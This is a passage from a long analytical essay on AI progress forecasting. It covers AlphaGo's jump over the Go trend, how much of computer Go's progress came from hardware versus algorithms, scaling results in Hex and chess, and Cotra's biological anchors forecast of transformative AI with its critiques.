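By this calculation, the program Yudkowsky was writing about was three to five years ahead of the trend. His figure of a decade became roughly right in 2017. The later rows are less certain, because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the differences between them. Silver's talk provides a partial check. According to Okun, the first AlphaGo could give four stones to the best earlier programs, the second could give three to the first, and Master was three stones stronger than the second. These handicaps add up to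 ten stones, while the ratings imply nearly thirteen, though Silver warned that the handicaps might not carry over to games with people.

Most of the surprise came with the January announcement. On the eve of the match with Lee Sedol, users of two public forecasting sites already gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

Yudkowsky thought the jump showed that a new algorithm can raise ability suddenly, even when no AI is improving itself. He also took it as a sign that neural networks were starting to generalise the way the human brain does, and that human intelligence might therefore be less complicated than people supposed.

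### How much the hardware explains

The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage replied to claims of a sudden leap. He thought AlphaGo was impressive, but argued that people were comparing the work of one or two programmers on modest machines with that of 15 to 20 people on an enormous one. To judge the progress in methods, one would first have to adjust for hardware, data and effort.

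His evidence on hardware came from DeepMind's own tests, which ran the same program on different machines at two seconds a move:

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

More hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, a gain of nearly 1,000 points. Brundage called the version with one GPU only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. It led Crazy Stone by 252 points, or just over one dan, although Crazy Stone had five seconds a move.

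But more than half of the gain in the table comes from the second GPU. The one-GPU version was probably limited by its GPU alone, since 40 search threads had to wait for that chip to evaluate their positions. With eight GPUs, AlphaGo still ran on one machine and was 961 points, or about four dan, ahead of Crazy Stone. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278 points, so the cluster explains about one dan of AlphaGo's lead.

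Even eight GPUs gave AlphaGo much more computing power than Crazy Stone had on 32 CPUs. The earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of how much Crazy Stone would have gained from a bigger machine. Going from 32 CPUs to 1,920 takes about six doublings. At 100 Elo points per doubling, Crazy Stone's rating would have risen to about 2,520, which is lower than AlphaGo's rating with two GPUs. This estimate is probably too high, because returns diminished in those experiments. On these figures, extra processors would have closed at most half of the gap between Crazy Stone and the largest version of AlphaGo.

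Brundage also made a forecast by extending the relation between GPUs and rating to about five minutes of thinking per move. He found that AlphaGo might reach Lee Sedol's level without any change to its software. He expected DeepMind to improve the software too, and thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning.

He pointed to the large dataset of KGS games and wrote that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo depended on it until DeepMind trained a version by self-play alone. DeepMind later did this with AlphaGo Zero, and also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first day of training. Human games were therefore unnecessary, though the program still needed millions of self-play games, which took computing power to produce.

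The difference in effort is harder to dismiss. Several members of the team were experts in computer Go. The trend before 2015 came from very small teams, so it is a poor baseline for a well-funded laboratory, although it was the only trend forecasters had.

Brundage also suggested that the range of human skill might be fairly narrow, since hardware alone could move a program through so much of it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to beyond the best professionals, and that they crossed only the last part of that range quickly.

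### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, discussed AlphaGo at length in September 2021, as part of a debate about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He estimated that Go programs usually improved by about a stone a year, and that the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of nearly four years earlier, in 2012. About one of those stones came from using more hardware during play.

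The later versions were harder to fit to the trend. Christiano first estimated that they were about six years ahead of it. Yudkowsky objected that someone might have chosen stones as the measure in hindsight to make the jump look predictable, and that Elo was the obvious choice. Christiano replied that his graph dated from before AlphaGo, but he redid the calculation in Elo points and got about ten years. By then the two hardly disagreed about how far ahead of the trend the final program was.

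They still disagreed about what this implied for AI in general. Christiano argued that very few people had been working on Go, so a serious effort could quickly make gains that nobody had yet pursued. In his view, once a technology is worth a lot of money, many people compete to improve it, and large jumps become rare. He expected AI to develop like semiconductors or aircraft, with steady improvement after crude beginnings.

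Yudkowsky did not accept that heavy investment makes progress smooth. In a passage that appears in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argued that AlphaGo contained very little new AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. Anyone could find earlier versions of its ideas, he wrote, but "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability".

DeepMind's results partly support him. The company compared policy networks of three sizes, which predicted 54.6%, 55.4% and 55.9% of human moves, from smallest to largest. Playing without search, the smallest won 36% of its games against the middle one, and the largest won 67%. A small, steady improvement in prediction can thus produce a large change in results. But the graph of playing strength also showed some precursors, since Darkforest and a version of Zen with neural networks were both improving quickly in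 the months before DeepMind's announcement.

Go doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it was a neglected problem and a new combination of methods also worked extremely well on it. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare in technology, but had not investigated whether DeepMind's game programs were an example. It added that a single jump, among many areas of AI without one, would do little to make others more likely. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as support for his own view without naming future events on which their predictions differed.

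### Evidence that would separate the views

Brundage wrote in 2016 that the most useful experiment would be to run darkforest on hardware equivalent to AlphaGo's, or to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a comparable cluster. DeepMind's tournament instead gave each rival the best hardware that the program supported, 32 CPUs for Crazy Stone and 8 for Zen. Neither of DeepMind's two AlphaGo papers reports a test on equal hardware, so the estimate of 2,520 points for Crazy Stone on 1,920 CPUs is an extrapolation.

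In DeepMind's published results, the later AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many TPUs as the version that played Lee Sedol and won all its games against it. In another test, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and combined each with the same search. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Together, these two changes equaled about five years of progress at the old trend's rate. Faster hardware during play therefore does not explain most of the later lead, although these tests don't show how much came from the computation used in training.

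Other evidence would have to come from inside DeepMind. Issawiki raises the question of how many designs the company tried before it found one that worked, and how strong the second-best was. If strength rose gradually over dozens of versions, the jump appeared partly because DeepMind published only occasionally. The case for sudden progress would be stronger if one change produced most of the jump. The published ratings rose by about 600 points in five months and 1,100 in the following ten, which is very fast, but they cover only a few finished versions.

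### Opponents trained to find mistakes

After AlphaGo's second win over Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky suggested that a superhuman machine's games might look even to human experts until it won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. In a note in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky 2016), he conceded that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated what he had written.

Later programs were much stronger but still had serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays above human level. They win by luring KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders, although they do not play Go well themselves.

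The same method worked against other superhuman programs without further training, so the flaw was probably not peculiar to KataGo. Human experts could also learn the method and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help during the game.

Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on games against the attack. A program that learns by playing itself encounters only a tiny fraction of the 10^170 legal positions, mostly from games in which both sides play sensibly. It may evaluate such positions very well but others poorly, and an opponent can exploit this by deliberately seeking unfamiliar positions.

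Forecasters in the 1990s asked when a program would beat the best professionals in normal play, and the answer is still 2016 or 2017. But a person who has learned a trick that exploits a program's weakness can beat a program that the world champion cannot beat in normal play. Only solving Go would guarantee that no such trick exists, and the size of the game is as much of an obstacle to solving it as it ever was.

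## How much of the progress came from computing power

DeepMind's tests showed that extra processors explained part of AlphaGo's lead over older programs. Hsu expected most of the progress in computer Go to come from faster machines, while people who dismissed brute force expected faster machines to contribute very little. Several researchers have since tried to measure how much hardware contributed over the field's whole history.

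### Three decades of programs on one line

Thompson, Ge and Manso made the broadest attempt to measure this in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, which compares performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For Go, they searched Go associations' records, tournament reports and a database assembled by Nick Wedd for games between programs and people, and asked programmers for missing details. To rate a program, they took its human opponent's rank, adjusted it for handicap stones, and converted the result into Elo points using the European Go Federation's scale.

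By this measure, Go programs have gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. Little is known about the machines that ran the early programs, so the comparison with computing power starts in 1990. From then on, the machines' speed in operations per second nearly doubled every year. The paper gives the total growth as about a hundred billion-fold in one place and 390 million-fold in another. Only the smaller figure fits the yearly rate, since doubling every year for 29 years would multiply speed by about 540 million.

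| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Elo points per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| Share of the variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Typical error in predicting a rating | 180 | 396 |

Computing power "explains" 49% of the variation in ratings in Go and 88% in chess, meaning that knowing a program's computing power reduces the squared error in guessing its rating by that much, compared with always guessing the average. The percentage measures how close the programs lie to a straight line relating rating to computing power. Go programs are still typically 396 points away from that line, and a player rated 396 points above its opponent would be expected to win ten games out of eleven.

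### What the regression can't separate

Thompson and colleagues read the 49% as the share of progress that came from computing power. Their other figures imply a much larger share. If each tenfold increase in computing power is worth 246 points and machines nearly double in speed every year, hardware would account for about 71 of the 84 points gained per year, or 85%, though the two rates cover slightly different periods. The same calculation for chess gives 90%.

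These higher figures aren't reliable either, because software was improving over the same years. Suppose computers become ten times faster every three and a half years, which adds 100 points, and better algorithms add 40 points a year. In that time, programs gain 100 points from hardware and 140 from algorithms. A regression on computing power alone would give 240 points per tenfold increase and could fit the data almost perfectly, even though more than half of the gain came from algorithms.

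The paper argues that computing power causes the improvement, because experiments in these fields show that running the same method for longer gives better results, and because organisations would hardly have spent so much on larger machines if they didn't help. These arguments show that computing power matters, but not how much of the 246 points came from it. The paper's conclusion attributes half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

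A stricter test in the paper's supplement compares changes in computing power with changes in rating, instead of comparing their levels. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power drops only slightly, to 209 points, but computing power now explains 24% of the variation. In chess, the gain drops to 93 points and the share explained drops to 3%. The chess result is hard to trust because its typical error, 1,767 points, is about half the rating of the best program. Still, a measure that ranks chess far above Go in one test and far below it in the other is a poor guide to how much hardware mattered in each game.

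Some of the difference between 88% and 49% probably arose because Go programs changed method twice. Chess programs used alpha-beta search for most of the period, so faster machines mostly ran the same kind of program. In Go, two programs with equal computing power could be hundreds of points apart because one used playouts or neural networks and the other did not. Ratings inferred from a few handicap games also add noise. The measures of computing power also differ between the two games. For chess, the measure is positions searched per second, which a programmer can raise by writing faster code.

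### Computation before the game and during it

Johnson, Hsu and Hearn all asked how fast a machine would have to be during a game. That was the right question for Deep Blue, which did nearly all of its computation during play. A program that learns also does computation before the game, and can reuse the result in every game it plays. KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019, trained for about 1.4 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. In one test match it played on a single processor of the same type, taking nine seconds a move. At that pace and about 120 moves a game, its training took as much computation as playing 40,000 games.

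Training compute grew much faster than Moore's law implied. OpenAI estimated that it rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years, and at that rate it would have grown only about sixfold in five years. Faster chips contributed, but OpenAI attributes most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. During play, however, AlphaGo Zero used only a twelfth as much hardware as the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

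The old forecasts didn't account for this shift. Their hardware trend was roughly right about the speed of the machine used during a game, but it left out the training computation that made a small machine sufficient. Thompson and colleagues' measure has the same gap, since operations per second don't show how long a program trained.

Training can replace some of the computation used in search because a network like AlphaGo Zero's learns to predict what a search would find. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical in 2026, compares this to moving the first 1,000 simulations of a search into the network (*Eric Jang*, Dwarkesh Podcast).

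### Trading training for search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this exchange in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex is suitable because its rules stay the same on a board of any size, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, providing a fixed standard of comparison. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and tested 2,800 saved versions against each other.

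On the 9×9 board, a program trained ten times as much needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A network that needs to search 450 positions per move would need about 30 after ten times the training, and about two after a hundred times. This trade-off ends when there is no search left to remove. Jones had expected search during play to take much less computation than training, because search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all positions.

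Until a program comes close to perfect play, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's training compute therefore wins about two games in three. Jones points out that the odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won, but says this may be a coincidence.

The gain of 500 points was the same on every board size, although larger boards needed more compute to reach a given level of play. Each step up in size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplied it by 7^6, or about 118,000. Over the same range, the number of ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and empty cells grows from 3^9 to 3^81, a factor of about 2×10^34, though most of these arrangements would never arise in play.

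Board size matters, and Jones could predict the results on larger boards from those on smaller ones. But the compute needed grew far more slowly than the number of arrangements, and only experiments could show how much more slowly. A forecaster in 1997 could not have used even an exact count of the positions on a 19×19 Go board to work out the compute needed to learn the game.

Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength as compute or board size increased, and found none. Jones thought this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago. If their results carry over to Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have been stronger with networks up to a hundred times larger, trained with the same amount of compute.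 They warn that Go may follow a different pattern. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, which matters when the time for each move is limited.

### What a superhuman Go program costs to train

After AlphaZero showed that a program could learn Go from scratch, others tried to do it with less compute. Their results directly measure algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

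| Program | Training hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 50 GPUs for about 29 days | 4 GPU-years |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | 2,000 GPUs for 13 to 14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, June 2019 | about 27 GPUs for 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

The AlphaGo figure is the sum of the three training stages that DeepMind reported. The other three figures come from *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduces KataGo. Only the last two rows are closely comparable, because the chips differ and AlphaGo also learned from human games. KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF's computation and became slightly stronger, winning 60% to 64% of their games. Hardware improving at the usual rates of Moore's law would have taken 8 to 11 years to produce the same gain.

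The amount of computing power used to train AlphaZero is less certain. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) puts its Go training at roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, or 171 TPU-years, which is four times Wu's figure. Any estimate of the computing power saved since AlphaZero is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of four.

To find out where KataGo's saving came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

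| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Searching thoroughly on only some moves, so that more games are finished | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then dropping the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Letting distant parts of the board inform each other in the network | 1.60 times |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
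| Supplying facts about Go, such as liberties and ladders | 1.55 times |

The product of these factors is about nine. Wu thinks this understates the effect, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the short test runs ended. He also thinks some of the remaining difference from ELF comes from engineering.

Predicting the score and the ownership of each point reduced training more than any other technique. O Meien had suspected in 2013 that programs were wasting this information, and using it cut the training KataGo needed by about two-fifths. According to Wu, a program trained only on wins and losses has to infer which part of the board it misjudged, whereas a map of who owned each point shows this directly.

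Later efficiency gains were smaller. KataGo's 2020 training run was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as its 2019 run and surpassed it in 12 to 14 days. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Two-Player Games*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) dropped tree search from training. Their method was up to four times as efficient as existing ones on five small games, including 9×9 Go, but they did not test it on the full board.

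Although reaching a given level of strength came to require less computation, the total used did not fall. By 2022, according to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's latest networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the 2019 run and roughly equal to the 41 years of processor time that Wu gives for AlphaZero. Volunteers now supply the computation, and by spring 2026 they had contributed nearly 93 million training games, compared with 4.2 million in the 2019 run. The strongest network listed on KataGo's training site in March 2026 nevertheless came from a contributor who trained it mostly on existing public games, using a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network during training).

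Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented compute, partly because language models write the code. *AutoGo* reports that the best network from Jang's own project wins 77% of its games against KataGo's latest stable release. By Jang's preliminary count, the project used about 3,000 hours of processor time, a quarter of what KataGo used in 2019, although it does not seem to have started from random play as KataGo did.

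### Old chess engines on new machines

Chess researchers can test hardware and software separately by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Thompson and colleagues cite two sets of such experiments by Hippke. In the first, Hippke found that a modern engine on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov, three years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

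Hippke also ran the opposite test, pitting Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, on a modern machine against Stockfish 13, one of the strongest engines of 2021. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Modern hardware therefore did not come close to making up for 25 years of better software, but a result this one-sided can't show how much stronger Stockfish was.

Between 2013 and 2021, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast for chess. Hippke estimated that this explained 30% to 50% of the rating gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, and that better software explained the rest. This share varies between periods because each further doubling of speed adds fewer rating points.

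Paul Christiano used Hippke's measurements to estimate how much software and hardware progress would each have reduced the cost of winning the 1995 computer chess championship. With software from about twenty years later, a team could have won using about 50 times less computation than the actual winner. With modern hardware and the old software, the computation would have cost well over 1,000 times less. At the 1995 standard of play, hardware progress therefore reduced the cost much more than software progress did.

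At the 2015 level of performance, the answer is reversed. The old programs gain so little from extra speed there that no realistic amount of hardware would bring them up to that level, so nearly all the progress came from software. The two answers cover the same twenty years and differ only in the level of performance used to compare the programs.

A simple model reproduces this pattern if rating rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, plus a fixed yearly gain from software. If computing power grows exponentially, its yearly contribution shrinks as 1/t, where t is the time since the start, while software's stays constant. Hardware therefore contributes more early on and software more later, even though computing power keeps growing at the same exponential rate and software keeps adding the same amount each year.

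Go has no equally thorough set of swaps, but the earlier figures allow a rough estimate. Crazy Stone was 1,810 Elo points below the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. At 100 points per doubling of playouts, closing that gap with hardware alone would take 18 doublings, or 27 to 36 years. Reaching AlphaGo Zero would take 33 doublings, or 49 to 65 years. Both estimates are probably too short, because the gain per doubling shrinks. Hardware could affordably replace better methods at the level of a strong amateur, but not at the level of AlphaGo Zero.

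Some of the progress credited to software also came from computing power. Engine developers use large amounts of computation to test and tune their programs, and recent chess engines evaluate positions with neural networks that take computation to train. Christiano chose Stockfish 8, which predates those networks, to keep this contribution small. It is much harder to exclude in Go, where programs get most of their strength from learning.

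### Whether Go bears out the "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have won by a large margin, mainly because the cost of computation kept falling. Researchers who build in human knowledge get results sooner, but they work as if their machines would never get faster, and over a somewhat longer period simpler methods overtake theirs. Sutton recalls that chess researchers who had tried to reproduce human understanding were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov. In Go, too, he writes, years of work on building in human knowledge lost out to large-scale search and learning.

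Much of the record supports Sutton's account, above all the success of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero without human games or hand-written knowledge of strategy. Even the knowledge that KataGo put back fits it, since the two Go-specific techniques in Wu's list speed up training by a factor of about 2.6, which improvements in hardware would match in two to three years. Wu views such techniques more favourably and concludes that AlphaZero's success without them is "far from obsoleting them".

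The other reading is that without tree search and learned evaluation, the same hardware would have achieved little. What an extra doubling of speed was worth depended on the method:

| Programs | Elo points per doubling of speed or playouts |
|---|---|
| Traditional Go programs before 2006 | very few |
| Monte Carlo tree search, 2008–2011 | about 100 |
| KataGo's recent networks | 150–250 |

The last row is an estimate from KataGo's training site, and games between related networks tend to exaggerate such differences. The increase is still large enough to suggest that each new method also made the hardware it ran on more useful. Dividing the credit by percentage therefore works badly. Faster machines helped the traditional methods very little, so almost any gain from hardware after 2006 also depended on the change of method.

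The new methods depended on hardware just as much. If someone had taken AlphaGo's complete design back to 1997 and spent the same budget on computers, those computers would have been roughly 500 to 4,000 times slower, because eighteen years of Moore's law is 9 to 12 doublings. Training that took 29 days in 2015 would have taken between 40 and 325 years.

Sutton's argument is compatible with all of this because it is about which kind of method wins in the end, not how much of the progress came from computing power. This limits its use for forecasting. In 2007, Hsu and Dailey both expected more computation to win at Go, but they disagreed by decades about the date. The bitter lesson would have supported both of their views, since both proposed general methods that improved with faster machines. Nobody could have predicted from it that the winning program would use most of its computation before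 the game began.

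## The 2020 biological anchors forecast of general AI

The hardware forecasts for Go counted the computation a machine would need during a game and left out training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast of general AI that is almost entirely about training. She estimated a 50% chance that by 2052 a developer could afford enough computation to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

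Cotra described the draft's estimates as "very much in flux" when she released it. The draft still became the best-known compute-anchored forecast, in which forecasters estimate how much compute a capability needs and predict that it will arrive when that much compute becomes available.

### From running a brain to training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a simpler forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work, scaled the result to the whole brain, and got about 10^13 calculations per second. He extended the hardware trend and expected human-level AI in about 2010.

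Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for climate research, passed that speed in 2002, earlier than predicted, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. Moravec's estimate of the speed needed to run a mind left out the computation needed to produce one.

Cotra took the brain's speed from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose central estimate was about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. According to *Forecasting transformative AI*, by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, she assumed that a transformative model would be about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. She then asked how many examples such a model would have to learn from and how long each would be.

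Cotra defined the effective horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. It matters because models learn from feedback, and some tasks give feedback slowly. She measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. The horizon is about one subjective second for a network that predicts the next word, but it could be years for one that learns to run a research project from whether the project succeeds or fails.

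The horizon in the middle of Cotra's range is about 3×10^4 subjective seconds, or nine hours. A model ten times the size of a brain uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so each example requires 3×10^20 FLOP. Training on about 10^14 examples therefore takes 3×10^34 FLOP.

Nobody knew which horizon was right, or whether this was the right way to use the brain at all. Cotra therefore used six estimates, the "biological anchors", and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises them as follows:

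| Anchor | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, up to 17 minutes per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3×10^34 | 30% |
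| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The two extremes show how much judgement went into the table. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs only about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor to 10^28 FLOP, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The unadjusted figure would also have implied a good chance that the models of 2020 were already large enough to be transformative, which they plainly weren't.

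For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any given time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons.

### How the anchors give a date

In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10^23 FLOP, nearly twelve orders of magnitude (powers of ten) short of the medium-horizon anchor. Three trends would close the gap. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists Cotra's assumptions about them:

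- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The Manhattan and Apollo projects had cost somewhat more than that.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

She also limited the total improvement in algorithms to a factor of 1,000 for the medium horizon and to factors from 100 to 100,000 for the others.

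A simplified calculation for the medium horizon shows how the parts fit together. It assumes that a dollar bought about 4×10^17 FLOP in 2025, which is roughly what Cotra's 2020 prices imply:

| | 2025 | 2044 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4×10^17 | 8×10^19 |
| Largest training run | $1 billion | $430 billion |
| FLOP a developer can afford | 4×10^26 | 3×10^31 |
| FLOP needed with that year's algorithms | 5×10^33 | 3×10^31 |

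If this anchor were certain, the date would be about 2044. Cotra's overall median is later because she put 40% of the weight on larger requirements. The full calculation gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Whether a brain is evidence about a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's failed forecast. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Similarly, the fact that a brain runs on about 20 watts is no reason to expect human-level AI in the year when a computer could first draw 20 watts.

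Eliezer Yudkowsky separately argued that Cotra's date was too late, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He offered few dates of his own, though Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

Some evidence supported the comparison with brains. Karnofsky describes a study by an Open Philanthropy intern, who looked for the most impressive things honeybees can do and concluded that AI models about the size of a honeybee's brain could do them too. But by the same estimates, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain, and it wrote fluent English. A network's size may indicate how capable it is overall, but it is a poor guide to which skills the network will have.

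Karnofsky's main defence, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, concedes much of the criticism. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra described. He also thought that compute was probably not the only obstacle and that a breakthrough could make her figures irrelevant. He valued the model because it showed that by 2060 developers would be "swimming in compute", with enough for almost any training run they could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so he thought it would be at least mildly surprising if they had not succeeded by then.

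Treating the forecast as an upper limit partly answers Yudkowsky's first objection, because it only requires that some very wasteful method would work if someone could pay for the compute, even if machines don't work like brains. It still assumes that someone would know how to set up the training, which no amount of compute guarantees.

The defence works less well for early dates, because an argument that compute will be plentiful by 2060 gives no reason to rule out a method that needs less compute by 2030. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%. He rejected higher estimates because long-horizon training would still be too expensive, suitable training data might take longer than 15 years to assemble, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new approach so soon. The point about expense depends on Cotra's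 estimates, so he was using the anchors to limit how early transformative AI might arrive as well as how late.

### A long report that depended on a few numbers

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) recounts a different objection from the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that despite the forecast's elaborate structure, its result depended mostly on an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement will eventually become affordable, even one based on the whole of evolution.

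Alexander never found this objection convincing, because a forecast that takes a trend as given can still be useful for calculating when the trend will reach a certain level. But nostalgebraist had added, almost in passing, that Cotra's figures for algorithmic progress had very little support. Cotra had said so herself: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They retrained six models published between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, between 1.2× and 1.4× a year. She reasoned that researchers had been able to work directly on the image benchmark,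 whereas nobody could measure progress towards a transformative model that did not yet exist.

Cotra set aside Grace's 2013 study of six fields, including Go, because most of it was not about machine learning and its results were hard to convert into compute saved. In Paul Christiano's summary of the study, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 13 to 36 months.

A 2022 forecasting tournament showed how much these inputs mattered. Hadshar reports that the median date moved to about 2090 when researchers left Cotra's anchors unchanged but put into her model the median answers of about 30 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments.

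| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending doubles every | 2–2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on algorithms, though their question covered only image recognition. Their spending forecast was already too low in 2023. Cotra's was much more accurate, and spending contributed more than any other input to the difference between the two results.

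In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because compute had been cheaper than she had assumed. Her reference chip was already out of date, large companies paid less than the listed price, and developers had learned to use more of each chip's capacity. Together these corrections lower the cost of compute by a factor of about ten, which moves the date in the simplified calculation above from 2044 to about 2040.

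Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, noted at about the same time that she had used single values for the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress. The spread of her final probabilities came mainly from the anchors, so it left out most of the uncertainty about how fast the gap would close.

### What had happened by 2026

Alexander judged in February 2026 that the forecast had been right about most things but about twenty years too late. His evidence came from John Crox's 2025 report card on a successor to Cotra's model, published by Tom Davidson in 2023. Crox replaced the assumed growth rates with measured ones. Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on hardware prices and spending. He also concluded that they had not accounted for training runs getting longer and had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 3× a year rather than the 1.3×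 they had assumed.

Cotra assumed progress would be slower than the image-recognition trend, when she should have assumed it would be faster. Alexander's explanation is that by 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the large savings. Progress is faster on tasks at the limit of what models can do. In chess, better software likewise mattered much more at the 2015 standard of play than at the 1995 standard.

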